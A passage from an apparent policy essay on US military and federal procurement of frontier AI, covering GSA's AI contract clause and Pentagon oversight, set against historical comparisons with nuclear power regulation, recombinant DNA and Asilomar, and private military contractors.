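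Microsoft's largest agreement was a production OT worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset. A congressman later revealed that most soldiers in a test had reported at least one physical impairment. By then the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and in 2025 Anduril took it over. A standard contract might have failed too, and officials told GAO that a well-written OT cannot make up for poor planning. But those officials seem to want more control once the sums get large. GAO examined 18 weapons projects, not a representative sample, and found that ten planned to move to standard contracts for production, partly to see the contractors' costs. Hegseth's default for software favours OTs instead.

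### GSA's contract clause

GSA made the government's most detailed attempt to write general terms for buying AI. On 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, it published a draft clause for companies selling AI through its main purchasing schedule. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft in the context of that break. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", close to the wording the Pentagon had demanded. It also said the system "must not refuse" a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Suppliers did not have to retrain a model to comply, so the rule targeted usage policies and filters more than refusals a model had learned in training.

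Industry objected to these terms, to a ban on foreign components and to GSA's use of an informal process. GSA extended the comment period and published a revised draft in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new draft dropped both the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. It limited the government's use of a model to the purposes in the contract. It also made one requirement stricter by saying that suppliers must "ensure" a model was free of ideological bias, where the March draft had asked for commercial efforts.

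The bargaining continued over the summer. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for lighter duties on developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026). Will (2026) describes objections from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia to the bias rules in the revised GSA AI clause and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

GSA issued the final clause as a temporary departure from its regulations, effective on 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, notes that it includes changes some industry groups had requested. Nvidia had argued that obligations should follow the data, and GSA now applies the clause only to subcontractors that handle government data. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, suppliers must make "reasonable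 efforts" to have their models answer factually, and GSA has removed most of the language about ideology. But the government can suspend a model at any time and run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety. Suppliers must also report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's safeguards.

The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* points out that the clause overrides any conflicting supplier terms. This could affect a firm's usage policy, though less than the March version would have, since that version itself forbade refusals based on such a policy.

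AI firms did much better with GSA than Anthropic did with the Pentagon. GSA had asked for public comments on a market-wide rule, so companies could object together without any one appearing to defy the government. The Pentagon was negotiating with suppliers one at a time, and other companies were ready to replace Anthropic. The California court's March injunction may also have made GSA more careful, but the published accounts attribute the result to industry's comments.

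In Deephouse and colleagues' terms, the firms were changing the standard as well as meeting it. Some of the changes they won make ordinary commercial sense. For example, a bookkeeping firm that uses a chatbot internally no longer has to follow rules for AI suppliers. GSA also took advice from outside the industry. Its definition of information that reveals how the government works resembles a proposal from Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University.

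### The firms' part in standards and testing

AI companies also help write the standards that buyers later cite. NIST developed its framework through workshops and public comments that included companies, academics and advocacy groups. Company employees also sit on the national committees that contribute to ISO standards. GSA's March draft asked suppliers for documentation consistent with the NIST framework, "such as system cards", the reports that AI companies write about their own models. In this way, a voluntary framework could become a contract term that a firm meets with a document it has already published.

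Independent testing would be better evidence. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, test their new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The centre has concentrated on dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Good results on those tests don't show that a model can tell a military truck from a school bus. Tech Jack Solutions, a weaker source, says the centre and GSA reportedly agreed in 2026 to improve how agencies evaluate AI before buying it.

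Testing still depends on the firms' cooperation. Trump repealed Biden's order requiring AI companies to disclose safety test results, and in 2026 he signed an order asking them to give the government 30 days to review new models before release. Volunteering probably earns a company more credit than obeying a rule would. The company can also stop, so officials who want access have a reason to keep the relationship friendly.

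### The traceability principle in practice

Traceability, one of the Pentagon's AI principles, means that the people who use an AI system should understand how it works and that others should be able to audit its data and methods. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit turned the principles into guidelines and gave contractors worksheets with questions such as how they would prevent manipulation of a model and evaluate its performance.

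According to Toh and Ayoub, a 2022 review by the unit found that contractors tended to omit sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". In 2025 the unit removed the guidelines from its website, and it is unclear whether anyone still follows them.

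This looks like decoupling, since the Pentagon had the forms but often lacked the information they were meant to collect. But an organisation that wanted only the appearance of traceability would have had little reason to investigate and record the failure. Some contractors may also have been protecting trade secrets. The frontier firms' agreements came three years after the review and require briefings on how well their models perform, so the Pentagon may know more about Claude or Gemini than it did about its suppliers' algorithms in 2022.

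The record on autonomous weapons is even harder to interpret. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever needed the senior review under Directive 3000.09, issued seven years earlier. In 2023 it declined to say whether this was still true. Perhaps no weapon qualified, or officials classified weapons in ways that avoided the review.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is right because much of the evidence is secret. The military's inventories of AI systems are secret, and agencies did not have to show Congress the list of high-impact uses they kept under Biden's memorandum. The Pentagon sends Congress a yearly list of OT agreements but does not publish it. The government also blacked out the section on system oversight in OpenAI's classified-network agreement. Some of this secrecy protects operations, since an enemy could exploit a published list of a targeting system's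 weaknesses. An enemy would probably learn little from the number of times officials had waived a test.

Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons and ended its contractor support. The office is responsible for 268 systems. In an exercise off California, the Navy had trouble coordinating drone boats that used Anduril's software and paused for safety. Anduril later said it had fixed the fault, and acknowledged the value of catching problems in controlled settings. With fewer testers, the Pentagon will probably find more such faults in the field rather than in tests.

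Shared standards make scrutiny possible, which is the best reply to the charge of decoupling. The 2022 reviewers could find missing answers only because there was a written set of questions. Since 2025 Congress has required the Pentagon to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 and give reasons for them, which would be impossible if the directive did not exist. In the California case, the Pentagon's practice of testing each model before installing it also helped Anthropic, because it weakened the claim that the company could secretly alter Claude.

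The reply is convincing where someone independent can see the results. A judge saw the installation procedures and congressional committees now see the waivers, but under Biden's memorandum agencies largely checked themselves. Toh and Ayoub object that the memorandum required no compliance reports to Congress or to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog. Congress could require them without making any target list public.

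## Nuclear power and biotechnology

Under Biden's memorandum, agencies largely checked their own use of AI. The United States once oversaw civilian nuclear power in a similar way. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made the country's nuclear weapons, encouraged companies to build reactors and decided whether those reactors were safe.

People often compare AI with nuclear power and genetic engineering. The developers of both technologies knew early on that their work might do serious harm, and they needed acceptance before they could show much benefit. Nuclear power won acceptance quickly and then lost much of it. Genetic engineering became a normal part of medicine, but many Europeans still don't want to eat genetically engineered crops.

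### From bombs to power stations

In 1946 Congress gave the government a near-monopoly of atomic energy, and in 1954 it reversed that policy. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), which the regulator itself published, attributes the reversal mostly to the Cold War. Forecasters expected the country to need atomic electricity eventually, but officials were more afraid that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. In 1953 Thomas Murray, a commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries in need of electricity would gravitate towards the Soviet Union if it won. AI firms make a similar argument about democratic leadership, with China in place of the Soviet Union.

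President Eisenhower made the peaceful side of the policy famous with his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, months after the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen device. He described the horror of nuclear war and proposed using nuclear energy for "the benefit of all mankind". The speech led to a programme that supplied equipment and information to schools, hospitals and laboratories around the world.

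In 1953, before companies could legally own reactors, those interested in the business founded a trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum. That year industry spokesmen also asked Congress for access to secret technical data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 largely granted that access, let companies build and own reactors, and required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage them and to write the safety rules.

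Even so, only five electricity companies or groups had announced plans to build a nuclear plant by August 1955, because atomic power was sure to cost more than coal at first. The AEC had to produce results while Democrats in Congress threatened to make it build plants itself.

### A regulator that needed reactors

One of the first applications came from a group of utilities that wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, a more advanced and less familiar design, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. Before the AEC decided on a permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. It issued the permit on 2 August 1956 by three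 votes to one, adding the word "conditional".

Walker and Wellock don't think the AEC was careless about safety. Its staff based rules on the best available science and never promised that accidents were impossible. But the lack of a reactor was obvious immediately, while officials could put off safety questions and found it easier to assume that scientists would answer them in time.

The AEC's critics in Congress got their reforms through an unusual bargain. The nuclear industry wanted protection against lawsuits. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other industry could get, but a bad accident might cost far more than that. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage, though its assumptions were extreme even then. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a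 plant near Chicago if the government didn't help.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million available from private insurers. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". He also attached the reforms that the AEC had been resisting, which made the expert panel's reports on licences public and required a public hearing for every reactor application. The AEC disliked these terms but accepted them to save the insurance.

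| Period | First layer of cover | Second layer of cover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million, private insurance | $500 million, government | $560 million |
| Mid-1970s | $125 million, private insurance | $435 million, government | $560 million |
| Today | $500 million per site, private insurance | Up to about $158 million from each large reactor | More than $16 billion |

The middle row, from a White House memo in the Ford Presidential Library, shows that the ceiling had not moved in almost two decades, while inflation had cut its value. The industry later replaced the government as the source of the second layer, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes as self-insurance. If an accident at one plant costs more than its own policy covers, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess. The total comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance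 and Disaster Relief*, which says the law encouraged investment by capping what each owner could owe.

The liability cap also covers government work. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021) explains that the Department of Energy must indemnify its contractors against public claims from a nuclear incident. According to the American Nuclear Society, the government can now grant these indemnities until the end of 2065.

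### How nuclear power lost acceptance

Weapons tests did the first real damage to public trust in nuclear power. In the late 1950s people learned that the tests were spreading radioactive fallout over distant towns, and that scientists disagreed about how harmful it was. Some of the worry carried over to power stations. In 1969 two scientists at a laboratory funded by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated that the radiation the AEC permitted could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year. Most specialists thought this greatly exaggerated, but the AEC still proposed cutting permitted releases about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public. Many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits. After one debate a student said of the government's expert, "we can't believe him."

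In 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had made a "mockery" of environmental law, and a new chairman told the industry to stop expecting the AEC to fight its political battles. Congress split the AEC in 1974, making a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for safety and another agency responsible for promoting energy. President Nixon had asked for the change partly to speed up licensing after the Arab oil embargo, so the split gave both the industry and its critics something they wanted.

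On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Some 144,000 people left the area over five days. Very little radiation escaped, including less than 20 curies of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, and studies over two decades found no rise in cancer attributable to the accident. Even so, one survey afterwards found, for the first time, more people against building new plants than in favour, though most people still didn't want to close the existing ones.

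President Carter appointed a 12-member commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny, wrote that its members ranged from strongly pro-nuclear to strongly anti-nuclear (Kemeny 1979, *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*). This range of views made the commission hard to dismiss as friendly to the industry.

In December 1979 the utilities founded their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* describes INPO as promoting excellence in training and management. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which published that paper, is the trade association that eventually succeeded the Atomic Industrial Forum, so it has an interest in a favorable account. INPO's teams visit each plant, grade it and report privately to the company's executives.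 The industry's mutual insurer, founded in 1980, takes the grades into account, so a bad grade costs the company money.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked because every utility believed another accident anywhere could put them all out of business. But INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The plant shut only when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to in 1987, after inspectors learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's pressure then helped push out the company's leaders. Private inspection seems to have worked best with a public regulator behind it.

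### What the media study found

*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, by William Gamson and Andre Modigliani (1989), is the best-known study of how people talked about nuclear power. It examines television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from 1945 to the 1980s and sorts their content into "packages", each with a central idea and a stock of images and slogans. One package presented nuclear power as progress, another as a route to energy independence, and a third as a runaway technology that its makers could no longer control. Other packages presented the industry as unaccountable, the plants as too expensive, or nuclear power as a devil's bargain, with real benefits but harm later.

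In the 1950s the progress package had almost no competition. Gamson and Modigliani linked this to a habit of dividing atomic energy into destructive bombs and productive reactors, which made it hard to think of a reactor as dangerous. The habit was so strong that when part of the fuel melted in a fast breeder reactor near Detroit in October 1966, the accident attracted little national attention. By 1979 the public had heard a decade of argument about reactor safety, and Three Mile Island became the most famous industrial accident in the country.

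Gamson and Modigliani compared these packages with opinion surveys. Support for nuclear power began to fall before the Three Mile Island accident and recovered somewhat after the burst of coverage that followed it died down. People were also more likely to approve of nuclear power in general than of a plant near their homes. Gamson and Modigliani treated news coverage and public opinion as parallel systems, and did not claim that the media caused these opinions. In their account, people combine what they hear in the news with their own experience and conversations. The study is therefore good evidence that the available stories changed, but weaker evidence that anyone could have changed opinion by choosing better stories.

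In Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet gives the Three Mile Island accident more weight, and says the framing of nuclear power changed permanently in 1979. The industry has tried hard to reverse that change, and companies and unions connected with it spent more than $600 million on lobbying in about a decade. The George W. Bush administration promoted nuclear power as a path to energy independence, and later as an answer to climate change. Ainsworth (2026) traces this shift in framing from unacceptable hazard to climate solution. But the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) ranks public opposition among the most important obstacles to new plants.

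*The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) argues instead that changes in financial and energy markets put the industry in trouble in the early 1970s, before the protests. The industry's supporters then defended it politically, and so visibly that they gave opponents a target. This resembles the vicious circle that Ashforth and Gibbs described, in which a display of legitimacy makes people suspicious. The timing supports part of the paper's account, since utilities placed their last orders for new plants in 1978, the year before the accident.

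### Nuclear power and military AI

Nuclear power began as a weapon, and its promoters pointed to hospitals and cheap electricity to try to win public acceptance. AI firms are moving in the opposite direction. They began with a product that people used for homework and email, and they now describe military work as more of the same. Fallout from weapons tests made people nervous about reactors, which suggests that an AI firm's military work could damage its civilian business too. A small sign of this is that Claude overtook ChatGPT in downloads after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Nuclear technology also moved from civilian to military use in some cases. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

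The state licensed nuclear companies and could keep a reactor shut, whereas in the dispute over Claude a company tried to restrain the state and lost it as a customer. The analogy is weakest here because the government did not buy most of the reactors it licensed, while the Pentagon writes the principles for military AI, buys the models and tests them. In 1974 Congress could separate the promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation by creating a new agency, but an AI safety agency inside the executive branch would still answer to the president, who commands the armed forces.

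Frontier firms signed their Pentagon agreements without a statute like Price-Anderson to cap what they might owe. The Pentagon can indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work, but it is unclear from the heavily redacted papers whether it has done so for these firms. They may not need a cap, because most people whom a targeting error might injure live abroad and have little prospect of winning damages in an American court, whereas a reactor accident would injure American voters who live nearby and can sue. The firms therefore had less reason than General Electric to ask for protection, and Congress could not offer them a bargain like that of 1957, which gave protection in exchange for public hearings.

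The closest AI equivalent to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the Frontier Model Forum, which works on safety tests but doesn't send teams into its members' offices to grade them. An AI version of INPO would be hard to build because AI firms compete for customers, while utilities mostly had local monopolies and could share their mistakes without losing business. When Anthropic lost its place on classified networks, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. An accident at one AI firm might frighten the others, as Rees thought accidents did in nuclear power, but it could also help them win a contract.

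It is also uncertain whether an AI accident would have the same effect. The public knew within days which machine had failed at Three Mile Island. If a model recommends the wrong building to an officer who approves the strike, outsiders may never learn that a model was involved, and the government can truthfully say that a person made the decision. Experts and officials react differently from the public. *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak* (Cohen and Lichter, 1983) found that regulators, experts and financiers still supported nuclear power after the accident. The Pentagon's buyers, who have long experience with weapons that fail, might likewise continue to support AI after an accident.

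State and local governments had real power over nuclear plants. New York refused to join in evacuation planning for the finished Shoreham plant on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed never to run it commercially. No state governor has that power over an AI model on a classified network. The nearest equivalent for AI is a local vote against a data centre, which affects a firm's civilian and military businesses alike.

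### The pause in genetic engineering

Genetic engineering began with scientists restraining themselves. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a common gut bacterium. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed a fairly simple way to move genes between organisms, so many laboratories would soon be able to do similar experiments.

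In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind could have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other involved DNA from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. Berg's group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, to write guidelines.

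About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could restart. Most were biologists, with some lawyers, physicians and journalists. They agreed to match precautions to risk. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They also agreed that scientists should not do the most dangerous experiments.

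The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but most said they would follow them. Genentech, the first well-known genetic engineering company, opened that year. Despite the guidelines, the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and appointed a board of residents to study the question. The board, one of the better examples of ordinary people judging a new technology, held months of hearings and then let the work proceed with some extra precautions.

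### What historians dispute about Asilomar

The original Asilomar conference has become the standard example of scientists behaving responsibly, although historians have found much to criticise in it. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, held a conference on AI at the same place. Its principles included avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was among the signatories.

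Critics of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA object mainly to what the organisers left out. The biologist David Baltimore opened the meeting by setting aside the ethics of altering human genes and the technology's possible use in biological warfare, and kept the discussion to laboratory safety. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) argued that this turned a broad political question into a technical one that biologists were best placed to answer. Wright also showed how the NIH relaxed its controls from 1978 as commercial interest grew and biologists lobbied against bills that would have made the rules binding on everybody. None of the bills passed. J. Benjamin Hurlbut's 2015 essay *Remembering the Future* criticised how people now use the story. In Hurlbut's view, it teaches that scientists should identify the risks of a new technology and that law and the public should follow.

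The organisers could reasonably answer that they had three and a half days and that laboratory safety was the question they could settle. The organisms they worried about have caused no known epidemic, which suggests that they overestimated the danger and that relaxing the rules was at least partly a response to evidence. The critics' objection about who sets the agenda still holds, because a group can be right about every risk it discusses and yet have chosen the risks that suited it.

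Both sides of this argument apply to the frontier firms' limits on use. Like the scientists at Asilomar, the firms chose which dangers to name. Anthropic's two bans, for example, do not cover targeting software that advises a human. Those bans did not bind OpenAI, which chose different limits.

Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that most of the scientists at Asilomar had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many of their successors worked for companies. The scientists who asked for a pause in 1974 would have done the experiments themselves, and the agency that funded much of the work supported them. A pause is much harder for AI. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months. The leading firms carried on, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter,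 launched xAI that summer.

### From guidelines to an industry

Insulin made by modified bacteria went on sale in 1982. Four years later the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, under which agencies would judge a biotechnology product by what it was, not by how it was made. The framework created no special law or new agency. Modified medicines would go to the Food and Drug Administration, plants that made their own pesticide to the Environmental Protection Agency, and crops to the Department of Agriculture. This gave companies regulative legitimacy and a useful way to describe their work, because it placed new products in familiar categories.

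Biotechnology companies also combined their trade groups. In 1993, an association that mainly represented larger firms merged with one for smaller firms to form the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO). This gave drug companies, seed companies and university spin-offs a single lobby, one annual convention and a common name for what they did. Frontier AI firms have nothing this unified for military work.

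Acceptance of genetically modified crops depended heavily on the audience, as the European response showed. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected beef, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. That autumn, modified soya from America reached European shops unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. Campaigners pulled up trial crops and supermarkets removed modified ingredients. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel later ruled that it had unduly delayed approvals. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban their cultivation.

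Europeans accepted insulin made with the same technology with little objection. This was most likely a matter of pragmatic legitimacy, because diabetics could see what they gained, while the first modified crops mostly helped farmers and seed companies. Monsanto, the American company behind the soya, made things worse by advertising the benefits heavily. In 1999 its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that the company had probably antagonised more people than it had persuaded.

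### Project BioShield

Biotechnology companies became national security suppliers after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001. Drug companies had no ordinary market for an anthrax vaccine, so the government created one through the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments against biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological attack.

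The first big contract, worth $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, went to VaxGen, a small Californian company. Large drug companies had mostly stayed away. The government would pay mainly on delivery. VaxGen had trouble with the vaccine's stability and missed its deadlines, and officials cancelled the contract in December 2006. That month Congress created an agency that could pay companies during development. Congress had already given the makers of emergency medicines broad immunity from lawsuits in 2005.

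Like the frontier firms' first agreements, VaxGen's contract had a headline value far above the money received. But the frontier firms could sell the same model to banks and schools, while VaxGen had one customer for its vaccine and little other business. Having other customers gives an AI firm more freedom to refuse terms, and is partly why Anthropic survived losing the Pentagon's business.

### Biotechnology and military AI

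| Point | Nuclear power | Biotechnology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | Weapon to civilian use | Laboratory to medicine and farming, then biodefence | Civilian product to military use |
| Who restrained whom | The state restrained companies | Scientists restrained themselves, then their funder did | A firm tried to restrain the state |
| Legal protection | Statutory cap since 1957 | Immunity for emergency medicines since 2005 | No statutory cap |
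| Independent inspection | A separate regulator from 1975 and INPO from 1979 | Approval before sale for medicines | Voluntary tests, and the Pentagon's own |
| Effect of an accident | More opponents than supporters of new plants | Gene therapy stalled, but other medicines did not | Hard to observe from outside |

Biotechnology's path looks closer to AI's, since both reached the military after the public had met them elsewhere. One important difference is that the state had already ruled out the offensive use of biology. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and an international treaty banning such weapons came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. American biotechnology companies that worked for the government were therefore helping to protect people from germs. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme despite the treaty and used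 genetic engineering in it. But because of the treaty, American companies did not have to decide how far to help with attack, a question that divides AI firms. No comparable treaty covers military AI.

BioShield's legal protection covers only products that the government has approved or authorised for an emergency, and an outside regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, examines the evidence. The AI agreements have no such condition, and the Pentagon itself tests the models it installs and uses. Medicines are easier to examine because they stay the same after approval and researchers can count how many patients recover in a trial. A model that helps to plan operations has no equally simple measure of success, and its maker replaces it every few months.

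Biotechnology's best-known accident was the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. The trial's leader had founded a company with an interest in the method. NIH rules required researchers to report serious adverse events promptly, but inquiries after the death found that those running similar trials had done so for only 39 of 691. The case set gene therapy back by years, but people kept using other biotechnology products, such as insulin. An accident with an AI firm's military models might likewise do little harm to its other business if the firm can persuade customers to see those models as a separate product.

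Europe is the more worrying precedent for AI firms. Genetically modified soya had not made anyone ill, but shoppers had just learned that officials were wrong about the safety of beef, so they did not trust the same officials' assurances about an unfamiliar food.

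## Private military contractors

Private military and security companies sell armed guards, military training and logistics, mainly to governments. They are the closest earlier case of a new kind of firm seeking state military contracts. Unlike the makers of nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops, which had to explain unfamiliar products, these companies had to distance themselves from the familiar label "mercenary".

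"Mercenary" has a narrow meaning in international law. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a mercenary must, among other things, take a direct part in the fighting, do so mainly for private gain and be a national of neither side. An American guarding American diplomats in Baghdad does not meet that definition. Critics called such guards mercenaries anyway, so the companies needed moral legitimacy more than a legal defence.

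### The language of peacekeeping

Executive Outcomes, a South African company, fought for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone in the 1990s. According to *Private military and security companies' logos* (Cusumano, 2020), its founder, Eeben Barlow, coined the term "private military company" as an alternative to "mercenary". Barlow also gave the company ordinary corporate job titles and a logo, a chess knight, that could have belonged to a management consultancy.

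The British company Sandline caused an outcry by signing combat contracts with Papua New Guinea and Sierra Leone. After it closed in 2002, its founder, Tim Spicer, started Aegis. He changed both the service and the way he described it, selling protection instead of combat, and Aegis became one of the largest security companies in Iraq.

Doug Brooks founded the industry's trade association in April 2001, after a stay in Sierra Leone. First called the International Peace Operations Association, it is now the International Stability Operations Association (ISOA). Its six founding companies all supported peacekeeping missions in Africa. According to ISOA, Brooks drafted a code of conduct with charities and lawyers and showed it to the companies, which suggested no changes because their own policies already met it. ISOA presents this as a sign of high standards, but it also means that the code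 required nothing new of the companies.

Cusumano cites 2012 research by Jutta Joachim and Andrea Schneiker, which found that security companies had also adopted the language aid charities use to describe themselves, and that their advertisements often "show babies being fed, or boys laughing". The association's first members had some claim to this language because they worked with peacekeepers. It fitted less well after 2003, when the most lucrative contracts came from the US government in Iraq. Researchers have studied what the companies said much more than whether anyone believed it.

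Brooks (2007), in *Stability, Security, Transition, and Reconstruction (SSTR)*, told a defence industry audience that "no mission could succeed without contractors", which appealed to the buyer's interest more than to anyone's conscience. The talk divided the "Peace and Stability Industry" into logistics, private security and reform of local security forces, so armed guards appeared on the same list as medical services and construction. Fourteen years later the companies had persuaded their customers, but Brooks (2021), in *The Stability Operations Industry*, was still objecting that journalists and academics used the "derogatory label" of mercenary.

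### Abu Ghraib and Nisour Square

After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the occupation authorities gave American contractors immunity from Iraqi law. Photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, appeared in April 2004. Titan supplied translators to the prison and CACI supplied interrogators, and Army investigators implicated employees of both companies. Military courts convicted 11 soldiers, but prosecutors charged no contractors.

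The prisoners sued instead. Titan's successor settled for about $5 million. CACI fought for 16 years, arguing among other things that the Army had directed its interrogators. In November 2024 a jury awarded three former prisoners $42 million, and CACI appealed.

Erik Prince, a former Navy SEAL, founded Blackwater in 1997 to train soldiers. In 2004, the company began protecting American diplomats in Baghdad. Every diplomat it protected survived, but its guards drove aggressively and shot at people they thought might attack. On 16 September 2007, guards escorting a convoy killed 14 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square. An American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

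ISOA began reviewing Blackwater's compliance with its code in October 2007, and Blackwater left the association within days. ISOA could do nothing more, because a company that resigns from a voluntary association no longer has to answer its questions.

Blackwater renamed itself Xe in 2009 and Academi in 2011. Its first logo was a bear's paw inside a red gun sight. Xe replaced this with two plain letters, and Academi with book pages that look like shields. According to Cusumano, the company had earned about 90% of its revenue from federal contracts, and commentators thought the second name change saved its business.

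The new names probably mattered more to newspaper readers than to officials, who knew which company they were dealing with. In 2010, while the company was still called Xe, the State Department gave a place on its next protection contract to International Development Solutions, a joint venture that included an Xe affiliate.

Other companies also wanted to look less military. Cusumano compared the logos of ISOA's 35 members in 2005 with those of its 99 members in 2018, and found that the share using military symbols and colours had fallen below 10%. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies changed their image, because many of the new members may never have sold armed services.

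### The rules that followed

Governments and companies responded to the scandals with a series of documents, each more specific than the last. The Swiss government and the International Committee of the Red Cross had started talks in 2005, before Nisour Square. These led to the Montreux Document, which 17 states, including the United States, China and Iraq, finalised on 17 September 2008. It explains how existing international law applies to private military companies in armed conflict and recommends good practices, such as checking a company's record before hiring it, but creates no new legal duties. The Swiss foreign ministry's *Participating States of the Montreux Document* now lists 60 supporting states.

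Companies that signed the International Code of Conduct (2010) promised to follow rules on the use of force, detention, vetting, training, weapons and complaints. Several of these rules cover things that had gone wrong in Iraq. *Certifying Private Security Companies* (MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, 2019) recounts that industry and civil society disagreed over the Code's scope. Industry won, so the Code covers only "complex environments", meaning places where disaster or conflict has badly weakened the state. By 2013, 708 companies had signed.

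Signatories had to do little because nobody checked whether they complied. Two mechanisms followed to fill that gap. The first was an auditable standard, *ANSI/ASIS PSC.1-2012* (2012), which ASIS International, an American association of security professionals, wrote with Pentagon funding. It turns the principles of Montreux and the Code into procedures that an outside auditor can inspect, such as how a company assesses human rights risks and handles complaints. ISO 18788 (2015) is the international equivalent.

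The second was the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which governments, companies and civil society groups set up in Geneva in 2013. The three share its board seats equally. ICoCA certifies companies, monitors them and receives complaints. A company first hires a commercial auditor to certify it under PSC.1 or an ISO standard, and ICoCA then asks for further evidence on human rights. By 2018 ICoCA had only 92 member companies. Some of the 708 signatories to the code had closed or merged, but many others were apparently reluctant to pay for an inspection.

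| Document or body | Year | Whom it addresses | Place in US government contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreux Document | 2008 | States | None directly |
| International Code of Conduct | 2010 | Companies | Through membership of ICoCA |
| PSC.1 | 2012 | Companies | The Pentagon requires compliance, but no certificate |
| ICoCA | 2013 | Its member companies | The State Department requires membership for guarding diplomats |
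| ISO 18788 | 2015 | Companies | The Pentagon has accepted it instead of PSC.1 since 2016 |

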